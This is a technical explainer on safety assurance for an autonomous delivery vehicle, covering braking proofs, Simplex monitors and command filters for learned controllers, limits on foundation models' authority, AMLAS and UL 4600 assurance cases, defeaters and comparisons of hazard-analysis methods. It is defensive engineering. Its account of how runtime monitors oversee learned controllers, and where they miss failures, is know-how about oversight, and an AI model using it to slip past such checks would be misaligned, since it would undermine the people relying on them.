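|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 9 m |
| 0 | 0.2 s | 7 m |
| 5 | 0.2 s | 2 m |
| 7 | 0.2 s | 0 m |

The third row matches the team's earlier requirement for the detector. That requirement reserved 1 m for unforeseen errors, but the proof uses that 1 m to cover the gap between frames. If the overestimate grows from 2 m to 3 m, the report arrives at 14 m and the vehicle can hit the pedestrian at 3.2 m/s.

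The team can recover some of the margin by making the controller brake at a reported 27 m. The vehicle will then still brake at a true distance of 25 m if the estimate is 2 m too high, but it will also brake for some people who are further away. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) extends this idea by using data to learn a set around each estimate that contains the true value with high probability. The controller then plans for the whole set. In their experiments, it landed a quadcopter safely, while a controller without the set did not.

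A proof can be mathematically correct even though the contract it assumes is false. In low sun, for example, the delivery vehicle's detector often misses ten frames in a row, which breaks a contract that allows at most five. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* notes that researchers check such contracts only against data, because the perception system and its dependence on the surroundings are too complex for a proof. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore combines verification of the loop with validation in the environment where the system will operate.

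The delivery team therefore still needs its 1.5 million encounters, or a better way to collect evidence. But the proof simplifies testing, because the team can check the contract on recorded approaches without testing every combination of speed, distance and braking on the road. When the company installs a new detector, the braking proof stays valid and the team only has to recheck the contract.

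### The latest moment to take over

Engineers can also let an unproven controller drive and limit what it can do. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller drives the vehicle while a monitor checks whether the vehicle is about to cross a set limit. If so, a simpler controller with proven behaviour takes over.

For the delivery vehicle, the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s² until the vehicle stops. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second, so it must switch while the vehicle still has room for one more check. At 10 m/s, this point depends on four distances:

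15 m to stop + 1 m until the next check + 2 m overestimate + 2 m processing delay = 20 m

The monitor therefore switches when the reported distance falls to 20 m. If the first report comes at 25 m, the learned controller has half a second to slow the vehicle more gently. The monitor has to keep a reported pedestrian in memory through missed frames and reduce the recorded distance as the vehicle moves, because otherwise each missed frame would add another metre.

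The switching point also has to allow for the worst command the learned controller could give just before the switch. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 7 m/s and the monitor measures the distance exactly. The stopping distance is 8.4 m, and the vehicle travels another 0.7 m before the next check, for a total of 9.1 m. But if the learned controller is accelerating at 2 m/s², and the motor keeps pulling until the brakes act 0.6 s later, the vehicle reaches 8.2 m/s and needs 11.3 m in total. If the monitor switches at 9.1 m, the vehicle could hit the pedestrian at up to 4.7 m/s.

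A more flexible monitor can repeat the reachability calculation during the drive, using the current speed and grip. Zheng and colleagues cite research that does this within the available computing time.

A command filter, also called a shield, intervenes earlier and more gently. It leaves the learned controller in charge but changes or rejects unsafe commands. Suppose a parked van hides everything more than 10 m ahead. If the filter knows that distance exactly, it can calculate the highest speed at which the vehicle could stop for someone standing just out of sight:

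0.6 s × v + v² / (2 × 5 m/s²) = 10 m, so v ≈ 7.4 m/s

If the learned controller commands 9 m/s, the filter reduces this to 7.4 m/s. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining a filter for single bad commands with a full takeover when the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold.

### When the takeover is the hazard

The simple controller can also cause a crash. Suppose the detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian while a car is following 8 m behind the delivery vehicle. The simple controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 s and brakes equally hard. The car is travelling 7.5 m/s faster than the delivery vehicle when they collide, even though the monitor and the simple controller both worked as designed.

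If the simple controller braked at 2 m/s² instead, the same driver would stay at least 4 m behind. But from 10 m/s, braking this gently takes 25 m once the brakes begin to act, so the vehicle could not stop in time for a real pedestrian. From 7 m/s it takes only 12.3 m, and the vehicle would stop 1.6 m short of the pedestrian even with all the errors the contract allows. Driving more slowly where people are likely to appear therefore also makes a needless takeover less dangerous, because the controller can brake gently.

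On a wet road, where the vehicle needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s, no switching point is early enough. If the detector makes every error the contract allows, the vehicle can drive no faster than about 7.9 m/s. A filter has to enforce this limit before anyone comes into view.

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) turned a safety rule into a small program that monitors a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. The rule requires the detector to report a pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. In 100 difficult ones, the detector broke the rule 31 times, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. In one detected failure, low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor raised an alarm because it had been tracking the pedestrian, who disappeared without leaving the area.

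Zero false alarms in 100 scenarios is weak evidence that false alarms will be rare in a vehicle that will make thousands of trips. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate of needless interventions in such scenarios could be as high as 3.6%. Their experiment measured alarms but did not test whether the car could still stop in time.

The two missed failures show a limit of such rules. The detector had labelled pedestrians as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that forbids labelling a real pedestrian as a statue. This rule can be checked in a simulator, where the true identity of each object is recorded, but a vehicle on the road would need a second source of information, such as radar, to identify the real pedestrians.

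### Foundation models inside the limits

Some vehicles and robots now contain foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of text, images or actions. Even a small language model can have several billion parameters, far more than the largest network in the verification competition. Defining "correct" for all of its answers would also be difficult.

Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the foundation model's authority rather than trying to prove limits on its behaviour. The model helps build an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and uncertainties, which ordinary software can check against rules. A Simplex architecture then controls whether the resulting command reaches the vehicle. For example, a foundation model could read a handwritten "road closed" sign and propose a detour, while the filter still limits the vehicle's speed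 and the map limits where it may drive.

They also suggest using foundation models to draft specifications, monitors and proofs. An independent checker accepts or rejects each draft and returns any counterexample to the model. This works well if a machine can check the result, but less well for the requirement itself, because a formula can be consistent and still omit an exception in the original rule.

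The main weakness is that the description of the scene may be incomplete. As Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, if it omits a pedestrian, all the later reasoning can be formally correct and still reach false conclusions about the street. They recommend that the interface carry an "unknown" status so that the vehicle can slow down when the camera is blinded, but this helps only if the perception system detects the problem. Their paper is a research agenda, and it leaves open how to combine proofs, test results and monitor data into one claim about the whole system.

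### Assumptions that are hard to check

Every guarantee in this section has conditions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined which conditions researchers state. They selected 104 papers on cyber-physical systems from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 were about verification, 36 about control and 25 about runtime assurance. From these, they extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. An assumption could receive several labels, and the labels fell into four groups:

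| Group | Share of 637 labels | Example for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations of motion describe the vehicle well enough |
| External constraints | 19.0% | The pedestrian stands still |
| Physical | 18.7% | The brakes achieve 5 m/s² |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | The detector misses at most five frames in a row |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, with 27% of the labels. Even for safety guarantees, assumptions about perception and explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate. One exception in their sample guarantees safety only if at most a fixed number of measurements is missing in any window of a given length, much like the delivery vehicle's limit on missed frames.

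The study counts the assumptions that papers state and does not measure which ones anyone checks during operation. But an engineer can hardly build a monitor for an assumption that nobody wrote down. The small share for perception may also have other causes. Li and colleagues chose papers with explicit guarantees, which probably favours modelling, and their broad label for abstractions may cover some assumptions about sensors. They also left out security research, where an attacker may break an assumption on purpose.

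The delivery team can go through its own proof and look for a check for each assumption:

| Assumption | Check while driving |
|---|---|
| Speed is at most 10 m/s | Wheel sensors |
| Reports arrive within 0.2 s | Time stamps on the images |
| The brakes achieve 5 m/s² | Surface classifier beforehand, measured deceleration once braking starts |
| Distance is at most 2 m too large | Radar, or the change in reported distance as the vehicle approaches |
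| At most five frames are missed in a row | Gaps after a first report, but nothing reliable if no sensor ever reports the pedestrian |

Engineers can monitor the first two assumptions easily and almost completely. The last assumption matters most in the case of the pedestrian in low sun, but the team can check it reliably only on labelled recordings.

Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states. The delivery vehicle's proof assumes that the pedestrian becomes visible at 25 m. It doesn't cover someone stepping out from behind a parked car 12 m ahead, whom the vehicle would hit at 5.5 m/s or more. The team should record the starting range next to the guarantee and count how often real encounters begin outside it.

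## Building and judging the assurance case

The delivery team now has a hazard list, test results, a low-sun monitor and a braking proof. Someone still has to explain why these together justify letting the vehicle onto a public street. That explanation is the assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use.

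*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the vehicle slows to 7 m/s in low sun". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a log of test drives. An argument connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, the argument could be that the test drives covered the streets and times at which low sun occurs, so the vehicle should behave the same way on deliveries. The argument is easy to leave out because a claim with a test report next to it already looks complete.

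Finding a hazard is a different task from arguing that its control is sufficient. The team found that the detector misses pedestrians in low sun and lowered the vehicle's speed to 7 m/s in response. It can now mark the hazard "closed" in its log, but that records only that someone took a measure. The assurance case has to show that 7 m/s is slow enough, that the vehicle actually slows down, and that low sun is as rare as the team assumed. The National Academies list hazard analysis as the first of eight steps in a safety assessment and place safety cases in the sixth.

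### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of the assurance case that covers the learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages and labels 34 artefacts by letter. Eleven are inputs, such as the system description and ready-made argument patterns, and the other 23 are outputs, including a written argument at the end of each stage.

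| Stage | Main artefacts besides the argument | Example for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements allocated to the component (E) | Report a pedestrian in the path early enough for the vehicle to stop |
| 2. Safety requirements | Machine-learning safety requirements (H), validation results (J) | At most 17 missed frames in low sun at 7 m/s |
| 3. Data | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M), three datasets (N, O, P), generation log (Q), validation results (S) | A minimum number of images for each range of sun angles |
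| 4. Model learning | Development log (U), model (V), internal test results (X) | The detector, with the reasons for its detection threshold |
| 5. Verification | Verification results (Z) and log (AA) | Late reports on approaches the training team has never seen |
| 6. Deployment | Erroneous behaviour log (DD), integration test results (FF) | Test drives with camera, radar and brakes connected |

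In the scoping stage, the requirement does not yet include a metric or model type. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly assume that the system-level analysis has produced the right requirements. If the delivery team had forgotten to consider wet roads, the vehicle could be unsafe even with a flawless assurance case for the detector.

The second stage turns the allocated requirement into measurable requirements. These must always cover both performance and robustness (here, coping with inputs that differ somewhat from the training data). One way to validate them is to simulate a component that just meets them. For example, the delivery team could simulate a detector that misses exactly 17 frames at 7 m/s and check that the vehicle stops.

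In the data stage, the team specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. Completeness is rarely achievable. In the guidance's example, 43 road signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion give 16,856 combinations, so the team has to record which are missing and why that is acceptable. To show the value of accurate labels, Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a model for eye disease made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled each label by adjudication instead of a majority vote.

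Model learning and verification use separate test data. The developers test candidate models on the internal test set and may go back to an earlier stage. In the guidance's example, a model fails more often in bright sunlight, so the team goes back to collect more images. Independent testers then use verification data that the developers have not seen, because developers who know the difficult images can train a model to handle those images without fixing the general weakness.

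In the deployment stage, the team predicts the component's errors and shows that the rest of the system can tolerate them. The guidance gives the example of a detector that is right in 80% of frames, where the system compensates by following the majority of a series of frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time. But voting can also make detection worse. The delivery vehicle's detector finds a pedestrian in only 10% of low-sun frames, and the same vote lowers that rate to about 0.9%.

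Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency brake in a driving simulator. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers, and they published the software and all 34 artefacts. One requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the component misses a pedestrian in at most one image. This would be a poor requirement for the delivery vehicle, because the remaining 1% could all be low-sun encounters. Their 93% accuracy threshold comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, so anyone reusing it would first need to check it against their own limit on injuries.

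The project team also learned that simulator images were particularly limited as examples of what is not a pedestrian. The team had to agree on the formula for choosing between candidate models because it involved essential trade-offs. In the delivery vehicle, such a formula would set how many needless stops the company accepts to avoid one missed pedestrian.

### UL 4600 and the whole vehicle

AMLAS covers only the learned component and concentrates on models trained on labelled data before deployment. UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, extends the case to the whole vehicle. According to the National Academies, such a case documents all aspects of an autonomous system's safety, including design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigations. For the delivery vehicle, the case would also cover the brakes, the remote operator and the update server.

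UL 4600 also introduced safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI attaches a measurement and a threshold to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) explains the standard's distinction between lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, and leading ones, such as the number of low-confidence classifications. If the delivery team claims that at most 1% of encounters happen in low sun, a leading indicator could be the share of driving time spent heading towards a low sun.

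### From the top claim to low sun

The table shows one branch of the delivery vehicle's case, with invented evidence. As before, an encounter is an event in which a pedestrian standing in the path becomes visible at 25 m.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| C1. Within its ODD, the vehicle causes fewer than 1 × 10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour | C2 and similar claims for other situations |
| C2. It reacts too late in at most 5 of every million encounters | C3, brake tests, hardware failure rates |
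| C3. The sensors cause at most 2 of these 5 late reactions | C4, tests in other light |
| C4. Low sun accounts for at most 1 of these 2 | C5, C6, C7 |
| C5. At most 1% of encounters happen in low sun | Logs of the sun's position and the vehicles' headings |
| C6. The vehicle fails to slow to 7 m/s in at most 1 of 10,000 low-sun encounters | Review of the software that calculates the sun's position |
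| C7. At 7 m/s, camera and radar both report too late in at most 5 of every 100,000 low-sun encounters | 1,200 recorded approaches without a late camera report; radar tests with 2% missed |

The argument for C7 is that 1,200 approaches without a failure support a camera failure rate below 0.25%, and the radar misses 2% of pedestrians:

0.0025 × 0.02 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

For C4, the team adds up two ways to fail. Either the vehicle slows down and both sensors still report too late, or it does not slow down. In the latter case, the team gives the radar no credit and assumes a late reaction in 35% of encounters, as before:

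0.01 × (0.00005 + 0.0001 × 0.35) = 8.5 × 10⁻⁷

This is below one in a million. Every claim has support and the arithmetic is correct, yet C6 and C7 are both in trouble.

### Attacking the argument

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or inadequately supported. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim.

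Unrepresentative test data undercut C7. Suppose twelve volunteers took part in the 1,200 approaches, each making 100 in a single coat of their own. If detection in low sun depends mainly on the coat, the team has closer to 12 independent trials than 1,200. Twelve trials without a failure support only the claim that the camera's failure rate is below 22%. The real rate may still be 0.25%, but the team needs to test more people and coats to find out.

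Dependent channels rebut C7. The multiplication ignores the radar's known dependence on the camera, which makes it miss half of the pedestrians in low sun:

0.0025 × 0.5 = 1.25 × 10⁻³

This is 25 times the claimed rate. Low sun alone would now cause about 13 late reactions per million encounters, more than the 5 that the team allows for the whole vehicle. The engineers could make the radar keep weak echoes in low sun, though this would cause more needless stops, and then test both sensors together.

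C6 relies on an untested monitor. The review confirmed that the software calculates the sun's position correctly, but nobody has driven the vehicle towards a low sun to see whether it slows down. The clock could be wrong, or the speed command could arrive too late. If the vehicle slows down in only 95% of low-sun encounters, the other 5% cause:

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.35 = 1.75 × 10⁻⁴

That is 175 late reactions per million encounters, when the limit is 1 per million. Supporting the claimed rate by testing would take 30,000 low-sun encounters without a failure. A simpler rule might be easier to defend, such as a speed limit of 7 m/s during the two hours after sunrise and the two hours before sunset, whatever the vehicle's heading.

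Teams often record such objections poorly. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, noticed that several published defeaters amounted to little more than "unless it doesn't work". They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation and turned them into a card with six headings. A card for the radar problem could read:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | C7 multiplies the failure rates of camera and radar |
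| Why | The radar depends on the camera in low sun, so the combined rate is 25 times the claimed one |
| Who | A radar engineer and an assessor from outside the project |
| When | In low sun; found during a review of the radar software |
| Where | Camera, radar and the software that combines them |
| How | Keep weak echoes in low sun and repeat the tests with both sensors; remaining risk: more needless stops |

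Gohar and colleagues give a similar example. A drone combines radar, optical sensors and position signals from other aircraft, and the original argument counted this combination as redundancy. In some conditions, including near-horizon glare, the sensors disagree and the drone alternates between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it.

Their example also shows that a completed card still needs checking. The card lists delays of more than 1.5 s as violating a 2 s limit, but a delay can exceed 1.5 s and still be within the limit. The card also labels the affected claim C3.2, while the accompanying text has G1.2. Gohar and colleagues present their two case studies as a first demonstration and leave user studies to future work.

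### Which events reopen which claims

Even after the team has repaired the argument and all seven claims hold, a claim can stop holding at any time. The team should therefore decide in advance which events reopen which claims. Reopening a claim also reopens every claim above it.

| Event | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|
| Retrained detector or new camera | C7, and the tests in other light under C3 |
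| New radar software | C7, with both sensors tested together |
| Later timetable | C5 |
| New route | C5 and C6; C7 if the streets or the people look different |
| Late reaction in low sun | C4 to C7, until the team knows the cause |
| Report of clothing that hides people from similar detectors | C3 and C7 |

If a later timetable raises the share of encounters in low sun from 1% to 5%, low sun causes about 4.3 late reactions per million encounters, more than twice the sensors' entire allowance.

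Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage after retraining a model. The changed model clearly needs new verification as well, and the old verification data may no longer be suitable. If the training team studied the failed approaches to improve the detector, those approaches have in effect become development data, and the testers need new ones.

An incident can be evidence against a claim before anyone knows its cause. The fleet drives 25,000 hours a month and has about 2,500 encounters. If the calculated rate for C4 were right, a late reaction in low sun would occur about once in 39 years. A late reaction in low sun during the first month would be strong evidence that the rate is wrong. The company should then restrict driving in low sun while it investigates.

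Some researchers want to update cases continuously. According to Herd and Heinemann, Denney, Pai and Habli first presented the idea of dynamic safety cases in 2015. Herd and Heinemann's own method assigns each claim a degree of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. It examines the SPI over a short window of frames, of which r meet the threshold and s violate it:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

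The remainder is uncertainty, calculated with the same formula as in the earlier estimates for separate situations. The method then combines this result with the existing opinion about the claim. Windows without violations raise confidence gradually, but a violation immediately moves some of the belief to disbelief. The researchers depart from standard probability theory here so that the case reacts quickly to danger.

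They demonstrated this with a traffic-cone detector in the CARLA simulator. A frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Confidence dropped when the detector missed several cones, probably because the cones hid one another, and then recovered slowly. On the street, the delivery team would again need labelled samples or a second sensor to count the misses.

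The published procedure also counts frames without any cones as successes. Suppose 2% of the delivery vehicle's frames show a pedestrian in the path and the detector misses all of them. Over 100 frames, the procedure would count two failures and 98 successes, giving a belief of 98/102, or 96%, even though the detector never found a pedestrian. The team should count only encounters with pedestrians.

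Lee and colleagues propose automating more of the work. In their design, software imports each new test or monitoring result into a versioned safety case, a second tool checks the case for completeness and consistency, and a registry stores the approved versions. Their proposal is meant for generative AI, where a supplier may change a model without notice, but a company that buys its pedestrian detector could face the same problem. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a related approach in which operational monitoring can trigger a new safety evaluation.

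Automatic updating works for changes that somebody foresaw. Gohar and colleagues point out that continuous assurance frameworks need triggers specified in advance and do not handle changes of context. Software can replace the figure in C5 when the logs change, but it will not detect that a wider parcel rack has changed what "in the path" means. People therefore have to reread the whole argument at fixed intervals, even if no indicator has crossed its threshold.

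### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

A common objection is that the writers of an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence in its favour. *CoDefeater* (2024), a study of whether language models can find defeaters, repeats an example of this confirmation bias from earlier work, the crash of a Nimrod aircraft. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that implicit assumptions can create false confidence, and that an unsystematic search for defeaters can become superficial.

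An assurance case also requires considerable paperwork. Borg and colleagues report that even a single learned component with a minimal ODD led to a large safety case. If the delivery vehicle has three learned components, AMLAS requires 69 output artefacts. Writing them takes time, some of which engineers could use to collect more data, such as recordings of pedestrians in low sun.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for reforming assurance cases, acknowledges that confirmation bias is a natural concern. It calls competent external reviewers a good defence, but notes that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. It proposes making the search for defeaters a documented part of the case, much as a hazard log is part of safety engineering. It also describes the countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. For the delivery vehicle, someone would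 have to argue as convincingly as possible that the vehicle is unsafe, and the radar's 50% miss rate in low sun would be an obvious place to start. The manifesto also argues against verbose cases full of evidence that teams include "just in case".

This reply is persuasive when the bias is honest, but less so when a company wants to look thorough. A team can list dozens of trivial objections, resolve them all and leave out the serious one, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". The number of resolved defeaters is therefore a poor measure of quality.

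The evidence that these methods improve safety is much weaker than the evidence that engineers can use them. Borg and colleagues completed an assurance case for a system that exists only in a simulator. Herd and Heinemann also used simulation, and Lee and colleagues illustrated their templates with a government system for evaluating tenders. These demonstrations do not measure how many accidents or design flaws a case prevents. Accident rates would be hard to interpret, because a company that prepares its assurance case carefully probably also tests carefully. A test with planted flaws would be more informative, as it would be for the training-pipeline methods. It could, for example, compare how many of the flaws reviewers find with and without defeater cards.

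The delivery company's best reason to write a case is simply that C7 writes out the multiplication of the two failure rates, so a radar engineer can see it and object.

### Signs of a weak case

An assessor who has only a day can look for the following:

- The top claim says "safe" without an ODD version or a limit on risk.
- A claim describes an activity, such as "the team completed an FMEA", when it should describe a property of the vehicle.
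- The test report refers to a different model version, threshold or camera from the one on the vehicle.
- Two failure rates are multiplied, and the only evidence of independence is that the sensors are of different types.
- The number of trials counts frames, or repeated approaches with the same few people.
- A requirement's threshold comes from a published example, and nobody can trace it to an injury limit.
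- The training team had access to the verification data.
- An assumption has no owner and no check during operation.
- Every defeater is minor or resolved, and nobody from outside the project raised any of them.
- The case has the same date as before the last retraining, route change or incident.

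## Comparing the methods' coverage and choosing a combination

Few companies can afford every analysis described so far, and many of the methods would find the same hazards. Ideally, the delivery team would choose methods using studies that applied several of them to the same system. A few such studies exist, but they provide little information about learned components.

### FMEA and STPA on one braking system

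In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods on a forward collision avoidance system for cars. The system detects obstacles with radar, a camera and motion sensors, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already done the STPA for an earlier paper, *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (2014). Another, with 20 years' experience in industry, did the FMEA from the same documents without seeing the STPA results.

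The STPA produced 22 hazards and the FMEA 21. According to the paper's text, 13 hazards were common to both, 9 came only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA. The detailed list instead matches 11 STPA hazards with 13 FMEA entries, because two of the STPA hazards correspond to two entries each. That leaves 11 hazards that only STPA found. The paper's percentages fit this count and convert into the following numbers. A hazard can belong to more than one type.

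| Type of hazard | Only STPA (11) | Only FMEA (8) | Both (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| System | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sulaman and colleagues write that FMEA identified more component failures than STPA, but both identified six, and FMEA's figure is higher only as a percentage (6 of 8 against 6 of 11). Their broader conclusions are better supported. The two methods found similar types of hazard, neither found every hazard, and STPA described the causes in more detail. The researchers roughly estimated that both methods took about the same time.

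Two entries matter particularly for learned components. The FMEA lists "erroneous radar and camera", and the STPA lists incorrect input from object detection, with a malfunctioning camera or radar among the causes. The paper counts these as separate hazards, each found by one method, although they are nearly the same. Neither analyst named a circumstance, such as glare, in which a working camera leads to incorrect object detection.

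The analysts also disagreed about how serious the problem was. The STPA analyst called it catastrophic, while the FMEA analyst gave it a severity of 3 out of 5 and an RPN of 18. Only one FMEA entry, an attacker posing as a measuring device, had a lower RPN. It had the highest severity rating but the lowest occurrence rating, so its RPN was 15.

Each method had one analyst, so any difference in the results may come from the analyst rather than the method. The two analysts, who co-wrote the paper, worked separately, but the STPA analyst then made the first comparison of the results. The analysts mention no learned component and assumed a simple version of object detection, so the study cannot show what either method would find in a trained detector.

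### Other comparisons

Sun, Li and Zio (2022), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, evaluated the four methods for automatic emergency braking using a technology acceptance model. Such models predict whether people will adopt a tool from factors such as its expected usefulness and the effort it takes. Such an evaluation helps a company whose engineers might abandon a cumbersome method, but engineers can like a method that misses hazards. The researchers also discuss combining the four methods. They describe the braking system in terms of sensors, warnings and calculated deceleration, and do not mention a learned component or separate analysts.

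A controlled experiment reduces the influence of any one analyst. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and traffic collision avoidance. STPA covered a wider range of software safety requirements, but people with little or no experience needed more time to use it.

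This conflicts with Leveson and Thomas's claim, which Raeisdanaei and colleagues repeat, that STPA takes less time than older methods. Experience may explain the difference. Sulaman and colleagues also note that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA came from people involved in developing STPA.

Counts from different projects are hardly comparable. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios for a fully automated vehicle at the supplier Continental. Leveson and Thomas allow about ten hazards, so the 176 probably reflect how finely the analysts divided them rather than how dangerous the vehicle was.

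*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) is a newer comparison of methods, for centres that supervise ships remotely. It identifies existing work on harm that occurs without a fault for STPA and HAZOP, but none for FMEA or FRAM. It recommends either a broad method such as STPA, with extensions, or a technical method paired with one for human factors. The comparison covers only whether such work exists, not how well the methods perform.

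### Ninety-five papers on industrial systems

In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 95 papers published up to October 2025. They doubt that current methods can capture the complex failures of AI-driven industrial systems. They want to extend these methods with techniques such as continuously updated risk assessment and fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce errors and observe the effects.

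Morozov and colleagues give more of their reasoning in a manuscript version that covers 92 papers. They call STPA very promising overall but "not particularly helpful for software or AI components", because it focuses on the control architecture. They consider FMEA and HAZOP useful for preliminary analysis. They think intelligent fault injection may be the only option for AI components, although it reveals only some failures.

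The verdict on software is too harsh, since STPA did well on software in both the student experiment and the collision avoidance study. For AI components, the verdict is accurate for ordinary STPA, which leaves out the training process. All but two of the 31 papers surveyed by Qi and colleagues also left it out.

Besides using fault injection, the delivery team can inspect its training data for missing low-sun images. Morozov and colleagues may have seen little work of this kind. Only five papers in the manuscript address their question about AI. Their search excluded papers with "security", "attack", "threat", "development" or "deployment" in the abstract, which probably removed studies of training pipelines. Experts later suggested 24 more papers. The ratings also draw on the reviewers' own background knowledge, so they are informed judgements rather than measurements.

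### What each method covers

In the table, "finds causes" means the method helps a team discover the circumstances or acts behind a problem. "Effects only" means the team has to supply the cause. "By extension" means the team has to add something to the basic method.

A dagger (†) marks ratings supported by a study. The others are inferred from each method's procedure. The effort ratings for HAZOP, FMEA, STPA, fault trees and Bayesian networks come from Morozov and colleagues, and the other effort ratings are estimates based on the steps involved.

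| Method | Perception errors | Distribution shift | Security threats | Stage of use | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Effects only: causes depend on the team's memory | Does not cover: no prompt for later changes | By extension: guide words for tampering | Design | Moderate |
| FMEA | Effects only†: lists wrong camera output, not when it occurs | Does not cover: ratings become outdated unnoticed | By extension†: threats as failure modes | Design | Low to moderate |
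| STPA | Effects only†: links a wrong report to a command | By extension: training and updates as control loops | By extension: STPA-Sec | Concept onwards | Moderate |
| FRAM | Effects only: follows the extra work that errors create | Effects only: follows gradual changes through the work | Does not cover: looks at ordinary variation | Design, operation | Moderate to high |
| ML FMEA, dataset FMEA | Finds causes: gaps and faults in the data | Finds causes: unrepresentative data, drift | Does not cover: no prompt for tampering | Before and during training | Moderate |
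| HILLS | Finds causes: guide words for data and labels | By extension: repeat after a change | Finds causes: tampered data only | Training | High |
| DeepSTPA, UniSTPA | Finds causes: unsafe development decisions | Finds causes: gaps in data and feedback | By extension: STPA-Sec | Development, operation | High |
| CV-HAZOP with ISO 21448 | Finds causes†: its entries match difficult images | By extension: repeat for a new ODD | By extension: entries suggest deceptive patterns | Before data collection and tests | Moderate |
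| Hazard contribution modes | Effects only: accurate outputs that are still unsafe | Effects only: unexpected outputs in operation | Does not cover: no attacker | Design | Low |
| Simulation search | Effects only†: dangerous errors, not the images behind them | Does not cover: fixed probabilities | By extension: an attacker picks the disturbances | Once a simulator exists | High |
| Fault injection | Finds causes†: camera faults that produce misses | By extension: inject new conditions | By extension: inject false signals | Once a model exists | Moderate |
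| Fault trees, Bayesian networks | Effects only: the team supplies the causes | Effects only: recalculate risk for a new mix | By extension: attack trees | Design, testing | Moderate to high |
| Estimates per situation | Finds causes†: weak conditions, such as fog | Effects only: reweight known situations | Does not cover: attackers choose the inputs | Testing, operation | High |
| List of data assumptions | Does not cover: concerns changes, not existing errors | Finds causes: what could make each assumption false | Does not cover: accidental changes only | Before deployment | Low |
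| Runtime monitors | Effects only†: flag some errors, with many false alarms | Effects only†: flag unfamiliar images | By extension: need protection from tampering | Operation | High |
| TARA | Does not cover: starts from assets | Does not cover: needs an attacker | Finds causes: attack paths | Concept onwards | Moderate |
| STPA-Sec | Effects only: same as STPA | By extension: same as STPA | Finds causes: deliberate routes to unsafe commands | Concept onwards | Moderate |
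| Formal proofs | Effects only: how much error the vehicle tolerates | Does not cover: assume that limits still hold | By extension†: small image changes | Design | High |

Studies support only 10 of the 54 ratings, and only the three for FMEA and STPA come from a direct comparison between hazard analyses. The table is therefore better for finding gaps in a plan than for ranking two methods with similar entries.

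In principle, ML FMEA and TARA together would find causes in all three columns, but the team would not know which of the data faults and attack paths can injure anyone. The team also needs a method such as STPA to connect errors to the vehicle's movement.

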